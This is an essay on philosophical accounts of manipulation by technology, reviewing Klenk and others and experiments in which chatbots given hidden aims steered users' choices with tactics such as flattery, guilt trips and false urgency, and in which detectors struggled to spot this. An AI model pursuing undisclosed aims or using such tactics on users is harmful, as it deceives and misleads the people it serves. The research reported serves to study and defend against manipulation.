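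Neither comparison would detect an indifferent assistant that happened to give good reasons. To detect one, testers would have to vary which kinds of influence work. The table describes two hypothetical assistants, one trained only to reduce takeaway orders and the other trained to show users what bears on their decisions.

| What works better on this user | Reply from the assistant trained to reduce orders | Reply from the assistant trained to show what matters |
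|---|---|---|
| Shame | "You should be ashamed" | The pizza's salt content |
| Facts about salt | The pizza's salt content | The pizza's salt content |

The two replies in the bottom row are identical, but on Klenk's account only the assistant trained to reduce orders is manipulating the user. Its developers could confirm this by looking at what they trained it to do, but an outsider couldn't tell from that conversation alone.

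### What counts as revealing a reason?

Klenk admits that "revealing reasons" needs more explanation. In the 2021 manuscript, he says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. Feelings can help with this, so frightening pictures of diseased lungs are not manipulative if a health service chose them to make smokers grasp the risk. This improves on criteria that treat every appeal to emotion as suspicious.

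But it is unclear whether people can reveal reasons that they have just created. One of Klenk's examples of manipulation is a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. Her promise gives him a new reason to go to bed and tells him what it is. If the promise is still manipulative, it is hard to see why an employer who offers wages is not manipulating the staff. If it isn't, because she has told him about a real reason, then a robber who explains that he will shoot isn't manipulating his victim either, since he reveals an even stronger reason. Klenk is willing to count coercion as a kind of manipulation, so he would presumably say that only reasons independent of the influence matter. But that would not explain why offering wages isn't manipulative.

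Klenk's account also has difficulty with mixed aims. A doctor may quote survival rates both to help patients decide and to get them to agree. Engineers could build a recommender that gives some weight to watch time and some to how well its descriptions help people choose what to watch. Klenk says that an influence either is or isn't manipulative, depending on the influencer's ultimate motive, but a recommender with two weighted goals has no ultimate goal. It would make more sense to say that its choices are indifferent to users' reasons to some degree, depending on how much each goal affects them. Engineers could then also compare versions of the recommender.

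### Honest sellers and the interview suit

A third objection is that far too many people count as manipulators under this account. Klenk grants that it may cover many economic interactions, because sellers mostly want to sell and don't aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He answers that something can be manipulative without being wrong all things considered.

This is consistent, but it weakens one of his arguments against other views. He rejects the continuum from persuasion to coercion partly because it would make wearing a suit to an interview manipulation. Yet most applicants who wear a suit do so to make a good impression, and would wear it even if it gave the interviewer no useful information. By Klenk's definition, they are manipulating the interviewer. He could reply that the suit reveals a reason to hire them, since it shows that they take the job seriously, but that defence doesn't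 cover applicants who don't take it seriously and just want the salary. He could also call it harmless manipulation, but a defender of the continuum could say the same.

The poster about the new medicine raises the same problem. Klenk says that the marketer is not manipulative, but most marketers list a product's benefits because doing so sells it. If this marketer did it for that reason, the poster would count as manipulative on Klenk's account, just as the politician's arguments do. A seller who always told customers the truth because honest shops keep their customers would also count as manipulating them.

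One could avoid most of these cases by also requiring that the means fail to reveal reasons. The honest seller, the politician and the clear returns policy would then not be manipulative, the restarting clock still would be, and the suit would remain a borderline case. Klenk would have to give up the idea that manipulation depends entirely on why the influencer chose the means, but that idea does not seem worth keeping.

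### Does all generative AI manipulate?

In 2020 Klenk argued that some software might be manipulative by necessity. A recommender can learn that people aged 25 to 30 who like new experiences tend to be interested in travel. But it can know this without grasping that someone has a reason to travel, since on most theories people's reasons can't be inferred from their behaviour. If software can't grasp reasons, Klenk thought, it can't aim to reveal them, so any influence it aims to have will be manipulative.

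He has since become less sure. In a note to a 2022 chapter, he wonders whether something that cannot care about reasons is therefore manipulative, or whether the term doesn't apply to it at all. The 2024 article notes a risk that the account might count all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

Reading "aim" as function largely removes the problem. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but its function is to alert people to a reason to leave the building. If software can have the function of keeping people watching without intending to, it can also have the function of revealing reasons without understanding them. An assistant would have that function, at least roughly, if its developers had tested and adjusted it for how well it helped people compare mortgages.

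A language model trained only to predict text raises the opposite worry. Its outputs are not meant to have any particular effect on a reader, so it seems to fail the condition about aiming at an effect. Such a model could still produce a guilt trip by imitating human writing, a risk that Carroll and colleagues raise. Klenk's account may not count this as manipulation, even though the recipient would notice no difference.

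When Klenk wrote the article, he regarded generative AI trained for effective influence as a possible future development, but it is now ordinary practice. Meta's developers, for example, used engagement to choose what their social chatbots would learn from. On a strict reading of Klenk's account, such chatbots manipulate people whenever that training explains a reply, even when the reply is a good joke. This again suggests that the account needs a condition on what the influence is like, as well as on why it occurs.

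### An intention-free alternative

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and Eliot Michaelson add such a condition. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), these philosophers imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people, as measured by how long they watch and what they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are repelled but can't look away, and both groups watch and click. The engineer did not foresee this.

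Pepp and colleagues think it would be too broad to define unintended manipulation simply as influence that bypasses rational decision-making. In their counterexample, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very much like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has obviously not manipulated him.

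Their solution is that an influence is manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and exists partly because of that tendency. The algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's face, by contrast, isn't explained by its effect on Daniel.

Klenk can also explain why the stranger is innocent, since the stranger's appearance is not meant to affect Daniel. The two views differ over good arguments. Pepp and colleagues hold that manipulation must in some way bypass reason, so neither the politician's sound arguments nor a clear returns policy is manipulative, even if someone chose them only because they work. This is more plausible than Klenk's verdict, but their view inherits the problems with the idea of bypassing reason. Klenk's account covers the customer who sensibly gives up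 on a forty-minute phone call, while theirs apparently does not, because she has reasoned perfectly well.

Their description of the algorithm also includes a comparison with what viewers would rationally have chosen, which Klenk's account does not. This comparison is close to the against-values criterion and needs the same kind of baseline.

### Manipulated behaviour and injustice

Klenk has a separate account of manipulated behaviour, as distinct from the manipulative influence discussed so far. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. He begins with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Philosophers may disagree about whether Ava has intentions, but Klenk thinks Caleb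 was manipulated either way, because she violated his rights and this violation explains what he did.

In Klenk's account, whether a state of mind is manipulated depends on how it came about, not on whether it is correct. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to have it. According to Klenk, Iago owed him some concern for his reasons and showed none, and this injustice makes the belief manipulated.

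Klenk argues that manipulation requires an injustice by imagining Othello's story without one. If Iago had been honest, and Othello had become suspicious because of a bad dream or the onset of insanity, the result would have been tragic, but nobody would call it manipulation. Critics can point to harmless manipulation, such as flirting or an experiment whose subjects have agreed to take part. Klenk replies that these cases also involve a small injustice, though it may be well worth it. But when a chess player feints on one side of the board and attacks on the other, Klenk says the opponent has been fooled and not manipulated, because the rules don't require players to reveal their reasons. These replies are rather convenient, since it is hard to say what injustice the willing subjects of an experiment have suffered without first assuming that there must be one.

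Klenk argues that an injustice of the right kind is sufficient for manipulation, and he considers two apparent counterexamples. Someone who doesn't get the thanks they deserve may become aware of wanting to be thanked, and a hostage locked in a cellar with a piano may develop a passion for playing it (an example from the philosopher David Enoch). Neither seems manipulated. Klenk says that the injustice doesn't explain these desires in the relevant sense, because the desire was already there or would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. Presumably the hostage would also have learned to love the piano if a snowstorm had shut her in with it. But Othello would also have believed that his wife was unfaithful if an honest friend had mistakenly told him so. The same reasoning therefore seems to imply that Othello wasn't manipulated. Klenk acknowledges that a full defence would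 need an account of what makes an explanation relevant.

There are simpler counterexamples. If a thief steals a woman's bicycle, she may walk to work because of the theft when she would otherwise have cycled. She is the victim of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated her. Klenk discusses a similar case, taken from Langdon Winner, in which road underpasses are too low for some people to reach a public beach. He concludes that the city's architecture manipulates the people who stay away. It would be more natural to say that the city has shut them out.

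He also appeals to an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock. Participants read short versions of standard cases, including Othello's, and judged whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. They regarded the cases as manipulation but disagreed considerably about what made them so. Klenk argues that people are probably good at recognising manipulation because they evolved to detect cheats, and that all the participants could have been responding to injustice. However, injustice was not one of the four options. If injustice is what makes these cases manipulation, someone who answered "deceived" was no closer to the truth than on any other theory.

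The account's advantage for technology is that it doesn't require a manipulator. If people are entitled to the truth, and a recommender makes them more likely to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged, they may be manipulated even if the recommender is incapable of indifference. But to apply the account, one would have to decide what a video platform owes its viewers, which is probably harder than finding out what its engineers set it to maximise.

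### Indifference and the user's own values

In his 2022 chapter, Klenk argues against defining manipulation as leading people to act against their own values. For example, a nudge might help someone who wants to live carbon-neutral resist the temptation to book a transatlantic flight. The nudge serves their aims, but Klenk thinks it may still have manipulated them. In the Rathenau Instituut interview, Tjerk Timan, a policy analyst who appeared alongside Klenk, came closest to the definition Klenk rejects when he said that manipulation gets people to do something that they "do not entirely agree with".

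The flight example will not persuade anyone who thinks such nudges are harmless. But even if nudges are not manipulation, indifference can occur without conflicting with a person's values. Developers might train a running app only to get people to open it every day, and the app might learn that one user responds best to reminders that her marathon is six weeks away. She wants to train, would endorse training after any amount of reflection, and runs more often because of the reminders. The app is still as indifferent to her reasons as a feed that keeps her up until two in the morning.

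The reverse can happen too. Suppose developers had trained the chatbot only to help customers understand their options, but its information about the yearly plan was out of date. It would still lead some customers to buy a plan they would not have endorsed, but its reply would be an attempt to reveal a reason. The same goes for the accurate vaccine summary, if the chatbot offers it only to inform.

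A system that is indifferent to its users often leads them astray too, as the betting app does when it sends its offers on payday. But a system can be indifferent to all its users and lead only some of them astray, as the midnight feed does with the two nurses. Engineers could tell that the feed was indifferent to both nurses from what they had set it to maximise, but they would have to ask the nurses to find out which one it had led astray.

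## Good ends, consent and the wrongness of manipulation

A technology can meet one of these criteria and still get its user to do what he wanted to do anyway. It is then unclear whether anyone has wronged him. Klenk's health assistant, which tells a user with high blood pressure to be ashamed of ordering a salty pizza, has a good purpose, and the user agrees with his doctor that he should eat less salt. Suppose that its developers trained it only to reduce such orders, that it uses shame because shame works on him, and that he ends up feeling far worse than one pizza warrants. The message is manipulative by the indifference criterion and most versions of the mistake criterion, but not by the against-values criterion, because he eats less salt, as he would want to on reflection.

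### Always wrong, or wrong unless outweighed

If manipulation were absolutely wrong, no result could justify it, and the company should not send the message even to save the man's life. Few philosophers accept this, given cases like Tonya's bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two milder views. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, there is always some reason against it, even when it is justified. The assistant should then have made a plain remark about salt if that would have worked as well as shame. If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it, but some situations cancel that presumption completely, as when a footballer feints to get past a defender. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that manipulation is not wrong at all in some situations, and that in the rest it is wrong to a degree that other considerations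 can outweigh.

The plausibility of a view about when manipulation is wrong depends on how broadly it defines manipulation. In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Jacobs (2019) holds that manipulation is always impermissible, but follows Susser and colleagues in counting only hidden influence as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, argued in a 2025 book that manipulation is not typically bad. His definition is broad enough to include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

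Klenk's criterion is also broad enough to cover a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at the front. Klenk notes that manipulation is common in everyday life and that people often don't find it deeply troubling, and takes this to support the view that it is only *pro tanto* wrong. This seems to support the *prima facie* view at least as well, because if nobody minds where the salad is, there may be no wrong to outweigh.

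### Disrespect, and who knows best

One explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that manipulators fail to respect other people as agents. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that they treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) finds the same disrespect in a lie. During the Second World War, a pastor told American troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. The philosopher John Rawls, who was there, was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein thinks the pastor was treating the soldiers with contempt, even though he wanted to comfort them.

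On this explanation, an outcome that fits the user's values does little to justify the manipulation. Massimo Renzo says that manipulators who help people reach their own goals take those people's happiness as their end, but don't treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue those goals. The man with high blood pressure wants to eat less salt, but he has not chosen to do it by being miserable. Software presumably can't respect anyone, so the company would be the one failing to respect him, by building an assistant to reduce orders by whatever means worked.

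The other explanation is that people usually know best what suits their own lives. Sunstein raises this as an objection to paternalistic coercion, such as seat-belt laws, and says it also bears on why manipulation is wrong. The assistant has data on the man's blood pressure and purchases, but that data may not show that he ordered the pizza for his daughter's first visit in a year, or that shame usually makes him eat more the next day.

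This explanation is weaker when the outcome fits the user's values. If the assistant was right about what he would want, the remaining objection is that it risked being wrong, and that risk shrinks as it learns more about him. Sunstein adds that people can learn from their own errors. If an app shames a man out of every pizza, he may never learn to handle a craving. Sunstein also says that people perhaps have a right to make their own errors and direct their own lives. But that right doesn't depend on their knowing best, so it fits more naturally into an explanation based on respect.

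Respect therefore better explains why someone like the smoker whose app lied to her can complain of manipulation that did her good. The point about knowledge is more useful as a warning to companies, which may be too quick to believe they are serving their users' values.

Neither explanation rules out exceptions. Sunstein's mother told his father, who had an untreatable brain tumour, that the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong to do so.

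Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. In the case of the health assistant, that right would most obviously be privacy. If the man never agreed to let it look at his purchases, he has a complaint whatever the message said. But if he did agree, and still felt that the company should not have shamed him, Gibert would have to find another right it infringed or conclude that nobody had wronged him.

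### Nudges

The assistant also shows its user restaurant menus, and some dish has to come first. Defenders of nudges would compare this to a surgeon having to phrase the odds somehow, and would say that the first dish may as well be one with little salt. The reply about the job applicant on the crowded subway is right that being unavoidable doesn't justify an influence by itself, because some dish also has to come first when the company sorts the menu by the commission it earns on each dish.

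But the reply doesn't show that choosing the order deliberately is wrong. The job applicant's shove is objectionable because he meant to make his rival late. Putting the low-salt dishes first helps this user do something he is trying to do. He can easily scroll past them, and he would probably approve if the company told him about the ordering. These facts do more to justify the nudge than the lack of a neutral order does.

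The argument that framing is unavoidable doesn't apply to the shame message, because the assistant could have said nothing. The same is true of most notifications.

Nudges that only provide information seem safer, but someone still has to select the information. The encyclopedia's example is a nutrition label, which might lead shoppers to think about health when they would otherwise have thought about taste. There is no agreement about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The philosopher Andreas Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen?*, asks instead whether people will get used to relying on nudges and think for themselves less if nudges are everywhere. He allows that nudges might also make the moral side of everyday choices more visible.

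### Asking for it in advance

Now suppose that on Sunday the user told the assistant that explanations never work on him, and that it should shame him if he ordered anything salty. Both accounts of why manipulating him is wrong are then much weaker, because he has chosen the means as well as the goal, based on what he knows about himself.

Jacobs would say that the message is no longer manipulation if the user knows how it works, shares its goal and can easily ignore it. It is still manipulation by Klenk's criterion, because the assistant uses shame only for its effect, though Klenk leaves open whether consent can make manipulation permissible. It seems more accurate to say that the assistant manipulates the user with his permission, just as a boxer who agrees to a fight still gets punched but can't complain of assault.

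A man who has only ticked a box marked "help me eat less salt" has agreed to the goal, but not to being shamed into meeting it. Jacobs thinks that users of persuasive technology should consent separately to four things: its goal, the methods it uses to persuade them, the particular ways it will contact them, and what the company does with their data. For example, someone using an app to drink less might set a limit of two units of alcohol a week. The app would then ask whether they agree to track their drinking, to receive up to five texts a day and to let the company store the results. They could answer each question with "yes", "no" or "more info".

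Consent this specific can still fail to justify an influence. Jacobs describes Elisa, a young woman who exercises compulsively because of an eating disorder and uses a calorie-counting app. The app rewards her with trophies and lets her compare herself with other users, which may make her illness worse. She could understand and accept all four aspects, and even ask for harsher treatment, but complying would be wrong because her request would be a symptom of the illness.

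People may also agree because refusing would cause them problems. In another of Jacobs's examples, an employee recovering from burnout uses an app meant to help her return to work. She may no longer want to use it, but stopping could complicate her return.

### When he wants it to stop

On Thursday evening, with a pizza in his basket, the user tells the assistant to stop shaming him. He foresaw this on Sunday, when he consented to the arrangement. If he can end it whenever he is tempted, it doesn't bind him to anything. Jacobs considers a similar objection, that easy withdrawal makes it harder to keep people at a task long enough to change. Jacobs answers that persistence is worth pursuing only once consent is reasonably assured. This answer puts the user's wishes on Thursday first but doesn't quite explain why, since he also consented on Sunday.

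One reason to favor his Sunday choice is that he was calm and had time to think, so he was closer to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. This is evidence about which choice is better for him, but it doesn't tell the company who gets to decide, which is what it needs to know.

Thursday's self has the better claim to decide whether the shaming continues, because he is the one who will feel it and he now knows what it is like, which he could only guess at on Sunday. The assistant also can't reliably tell a craving from a change of mind. If it wrongly continues, a company is deliberately humiliating a customer who has told it not to, which is worse than wrongly stopping and letting him eat a pizza.

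Another reason is that the technology is more likely to have produced his continued agreement than his withdrawal. Jacobs points out that persuasive technology is meant to change people, so they may stop agreeing to things they once accepted. The reverse is more worrying, since months of shaming might convince him that he deserves it.

The assistant should still give some weight to Sunday's request. It could remind him once that he asked for this, and why, which would give him a reason and leave the decision to him. He could also have asked the app to hold any late-night order for an hour, which would bind him without working on his feelings. This delay is easier to defend because it is short, he knew when it would end, and nobody is trying to change his mind.

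When the stakes are higher, what someone asked for earlier can count for more against what she wants now. Suppose that Tonya, who has left an abusive partner, asked Irving in advance to do whatever it took to stop her from going back. If she wavers late one night, he may be justified in playing on her fears until morning. This could still be *pro tanto* wrong because, as the encyclopedia suggests, manipulation can reduce someone's autonomy for a while even if it increases it overall. But if she still wanted to go back after weeks of thinking about it, her earlier request would no longer entitle him to manipulate her.

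### The norms of honest discourse

Spahn proposes judging persuasive technology by the norms that people implicitly accept when they talk to each other. He takes four from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: speech should be comprehensible, true, sincere and appropriate to the situation. A Honda dashboard that glows green when the driver saves fuel and blue when the driver wastes it has to be understandable at a glance. An electricity meter might persuade people better if it exaggerated their costs, but that would break the norm of truth.

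Praise and blame are harder to check. If a cartoon figure on the meter says "Super!", someone must have decided how much electricity use deserves praise. The health assistant's message has the same problem, since the user can look up how much salt is in a pizza but not whether he should be ashamed.

Spahn applies the norm of sincerity to designers and companies, because it is doubtful whether a machine can be sincere. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. Appropriateness is the most difficult norm, because it concerns whether to persuade people at all, rather than leave them alone or compel them. Spahn doubts that any general rule could settle that question.

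Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, add a requirement of symmetry, meaning that each side can assess and answer the other's reasons, and either might change its mind. One-way communication is fine for a road sign, but they think it uses people as instruments when its purpose is to change behaviour. Most persuasive technology is one-way, so they want it to adapt to its users' values. Spahn says users should always be able to switch the persuasion off, ignore it, or adjust how often and how insistently it comes. This also supports letting the man stop the shaming on Thursday.

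Linder (2014), in *Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?*, objects that most persuasive technology gives its users no reasons or arguments, so the norms of discourse suit only a few of its methods. If these norms apply at all, they apply to the designers' intentions and reasons, and being open about those often conflicts with the aim of persuading people. The objection seems right about menu order or a hard-to-find cancel button, which assert nothing that could be true or sincere. Spahn avoids the problem only by using "communication" for any transfer of meaning through symbols, and he leaves open whether that use is metaphorical.

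Conversational AI fits the proposal better, because users can answer back. The man can say that the pizza is for his neighbours, and the assistant can apologise. But an assistant trained only to reduce orders might use his answer to reproach him more effectively, for example by asking whether he wants to make his neighbours ill too. Although each would respond to the other, only the man could be persuaded to change his aim. A stricter test of symmetry would be whether anything the user says can change what the assistant is trying to achieve.

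### What lay people count as manipulation

In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, the psychologists Osman and Bechlivanidis asked 961 people in 27 countries to describe a time they suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing accounted for 45% of the examples, research (typically psychology experiments) and the media for 11% each, politics for 3% and therapy for 2%. A 2018 study in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, described in Medical Xpress (2023), also found about 45% for marketing and advertising, with only 4% for social media. A typical example was a shop that pipes the smell of fresh bread into the street.

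These answers can't show that ordinary people think manipulation must be hidden, because the researchers asked only about influence outside people's awareness. Respondents had no reason to mention open pressure, such as a mother's weekly nagging.

Participants generally believed they had kept some free choice even when someone had manipulated them. Osman suggests in *Free Will* that people want to preserve a belief that they choose freely, and that how far they do so depends on what is at stake. If so, users may not be good judges of how much an assistant has influenced them.

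The evidence is mixed on whether context affects how serious people think manipulation is. Klenk reads Osman and Bechlivanidis's work as showing that it does. But among the 961 people, who rated both seriousness and their own concern, neither the context nor their age, education or politics reliably predicted most of the ratings. One possible reason is that they had chosen their own examples, and people may remember mainly the incidents that bothered them. In the three studies in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, by contrast, the researchers supplied the contexts. Osman also supplied them in an earlier study and did find differences. People rated conscious control higher than unconscious involvement in political settings, but lower in therapy.

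Klenk thinks developers should consult users about what counts as manipulation but should not let their answers settle the question. An AI system might persuade its users that covert influence and induced mistakes are legitimate persuasion, and those users would then report no complaints when surveyed.

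## What experiments with conversational AI measure

Asking users whether an AI system manipulated them will not settle the question if the system can persuade them that they have nothing to complain about. Since 2025, several research groups have instead given chatbots a hidden aim, let people talk to them, and measured how people's beliefs and choices changed. These often moved towards the chatbot's aim. Whether that shows manipulation, and by which criterion, depends on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

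### Steering people towards a bad option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine being a user with a problem. About half had something to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest had an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. The bad fitness trackers included one that looked like a scam and one that cost more than the user's budget. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

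All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers assigned participants to them at random. A neutral agent was instructed to help the user. A second had a hidden aim. It would score 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency. Each participant faced three problems, and the table gives the share of choices that changed.

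| Agent | Purchases: changed for the worse | Purchases: changed for the better | Emotional problems: changed for the worse | Emotional problems: changed for the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Switching from one bad option to another counts as a change for the worse, which may help explain the neutral agent's high figure for purchases. A hidden aim raised the share of such changes by about 30 percentage points compared with the neutral agent, for both kinds of problem.

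Of these experiments, this trial comes closest to measuring the against-values criterion, but it uses a different version for each kind of problem. For purchases, the best option was the one that fitted the imaginary user's stated needs and budget, so the trial measured whether the agent led people away from stated goals. For emotional problems, the researchers used an objective standard of what is good for people, choosing the best option based on psychological research into which ways of coping are associated with less anxiety and depression.

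Neither standard was the participant's own, so someone who would happily exceed a budget for a better fitness tracker counted as worse off for choosing it. Participants also had no money at stake, so they may have followed the agent's advice more readily than they would in a shop.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many choices changed. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to manipulate people, without special expertise. However, even the agent without the list had more than a hidden aim, because it was given the participant's personality scores and told to consider the vulnerabilities associated with them.

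### Process harm and outcome harm

In their March 2026 evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm occurs whenever someone deliberately tries to bypass or weaken a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails or turns out well. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against her interests. The smoker whose app invented signs of lung damage suffered process harm but, if quitting was good for her, probably no outcome harm.

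All manipulation involves process harm on their definition, though Marcia Baron, who thinks some manipulation is not wrong at all, would presumably disagree.

This is why they measured process harm and outcome harm separately. Their proxy for process harm was "propensity", the frequency of manipulative tactics, which applies the bypassed-reason criterion by counting the tactics that meet it. For outcome harm, they used "efficacy", the change in people's beliefs and actions.

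Participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One UK policy, for example, was to let the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side without admitting that this was its goal. One version of Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics. The other was told only to pursue the goal and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

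Participants then gave their view again. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For investments, 327 people changed sides and 175 did not when Gemini used manipulative tactics. Among people who read cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds of changing sides were therefore about 3.4 times as high with Gemini. But a move from 49 to 51 counted the same as a move from 10 to 90.

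The researchers also gave participants a chance to act on their views, but the effects on these actions were smaller. About 40% of those who talked to either version of Gemini about a policy agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. For investments, about 61% staked part of a bonus payment on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of card readers. Talking to Gemini about supplements made no clear difference to whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

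The weak results for supplements may be partly due to the comparison cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful about supplements, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testing a model on one subject does not show how it will behave on another. This seems right, although the cards may explain part of the difference between subjects.

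A similar problem affects the comparison between countries, because its figures combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For policies and supplements, participants in India were more likely to sign up or pay for something, even though their existing views strengthened less often. These differences show that the populations responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but they are not evidence that AI manipulation in particular works better in one country than another.

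In the conversations about policy only, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds.

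Participants showed less change when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Gemini may have used guilt trips mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt trips backfire.

The study's main weakness is that no participants talked to a version of Gemini meant to help them decide. The results show what a one-sided chatbot adds to one-sided cards, and some of that effect could come from good arguments and answers to people's questions. Efficacy is also a poor guide to outcome harm, because a participant who followed Gemini's advice counted the same way whether it had argued for the riskier investment or the safer one. The researchers could not ethically cause people real harm, so they measured how far people moved without establishing whether the move was bad for them.

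### Can a program detect manipulation from the text?

A person or program has to recognise manipulative tactics to count them. This is a problem if Klenk is right to doubt that a program could do so from the words alone. Emotional language, for example, is a poor sign of manipulation, because fair appeals can also use it and manipulation can occur without it.

His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" Suppose a student asks a study assistant to hold him to his promise to hand over a draft by Friday, and on Friday evening the assistant reminds him with those words. Suppose also that a companion app wants a user's phone number for marketing, and she once said she would share it. The app uses the same words because they tend to make people feel guilty enough to comply. A classifier given only the sentence could not distinguish the two cases. Adding the earlier messages might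 not be enough either, since both users did make a promise and the cases differ in why each system produced the sentence.

Several results fit this objection. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn users about manipulative replies as they appeared. Two members of the team labelled the tactics and hidden aims in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

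Akbulut and colleagues' language-model judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. It matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Clear cases are easier to judge than Klenk's example might suggest, but a count of manipulative replies in real conversations will depend heavily on the unclear ones.

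*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs that detect manipulation can predict its effects. In the study, known as PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and the UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. The chatbot had six versions. Four had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and two had none. Half of the versions used personal information about the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that even high-risk investments are generally worth making.

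This design comes closest to the hidden-influence criterion, because a chatbot could count as manipulative even if its undisclosed aim was good for the user. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that served that aim.

The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the conversations. Manipulation scores had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed (about −0.02 to 0.04). A general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.14. Predictions from language models given the conversation and the person's initial rating correlated much more strongly with the change, at 0.38 to 0.46. This may be partly because a person who starts near one end of the scale has little room to move except towards the other.

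Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not show that the detectors fail to detect manipulation. Manipulative influence differs from its effects, and the result is a reason to measure both, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

A small check within PUPPET also suggests that tactics may be the wrong thing to look for. Two people who read 17 of the conversations agreed fairly well on how strongly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim (0.80), but much less on which tactic it had used in a given turn (0.47). An aim may become visible over a whole conversation even when no single reply reveals it, especially to readers who know what aims to look for.

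Smith and colleagues had their chatbot write a plan before each reply, naming any tactic it would use and any hidden aim. They drew on these plans for their warnings. The plans contained the kind of information about motive that Klenk thinks a classifier needs, but ordinary chatbots don't provide it. A model that has learned from users' ratings to please them may not have a plan to reveal.

### When users can see the aim

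The resulting system, DISARM, points out hidden influence to users. To test its effect, the researchers recruited 488 people in the US and gave all of them a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from PUPPET. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could click the tag to see the relevant words, how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

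Without these warnings, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100. With them, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The chatbot may not have caused all of even that smaller shift, because the researchers picked topics that each participant had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. This would affect both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

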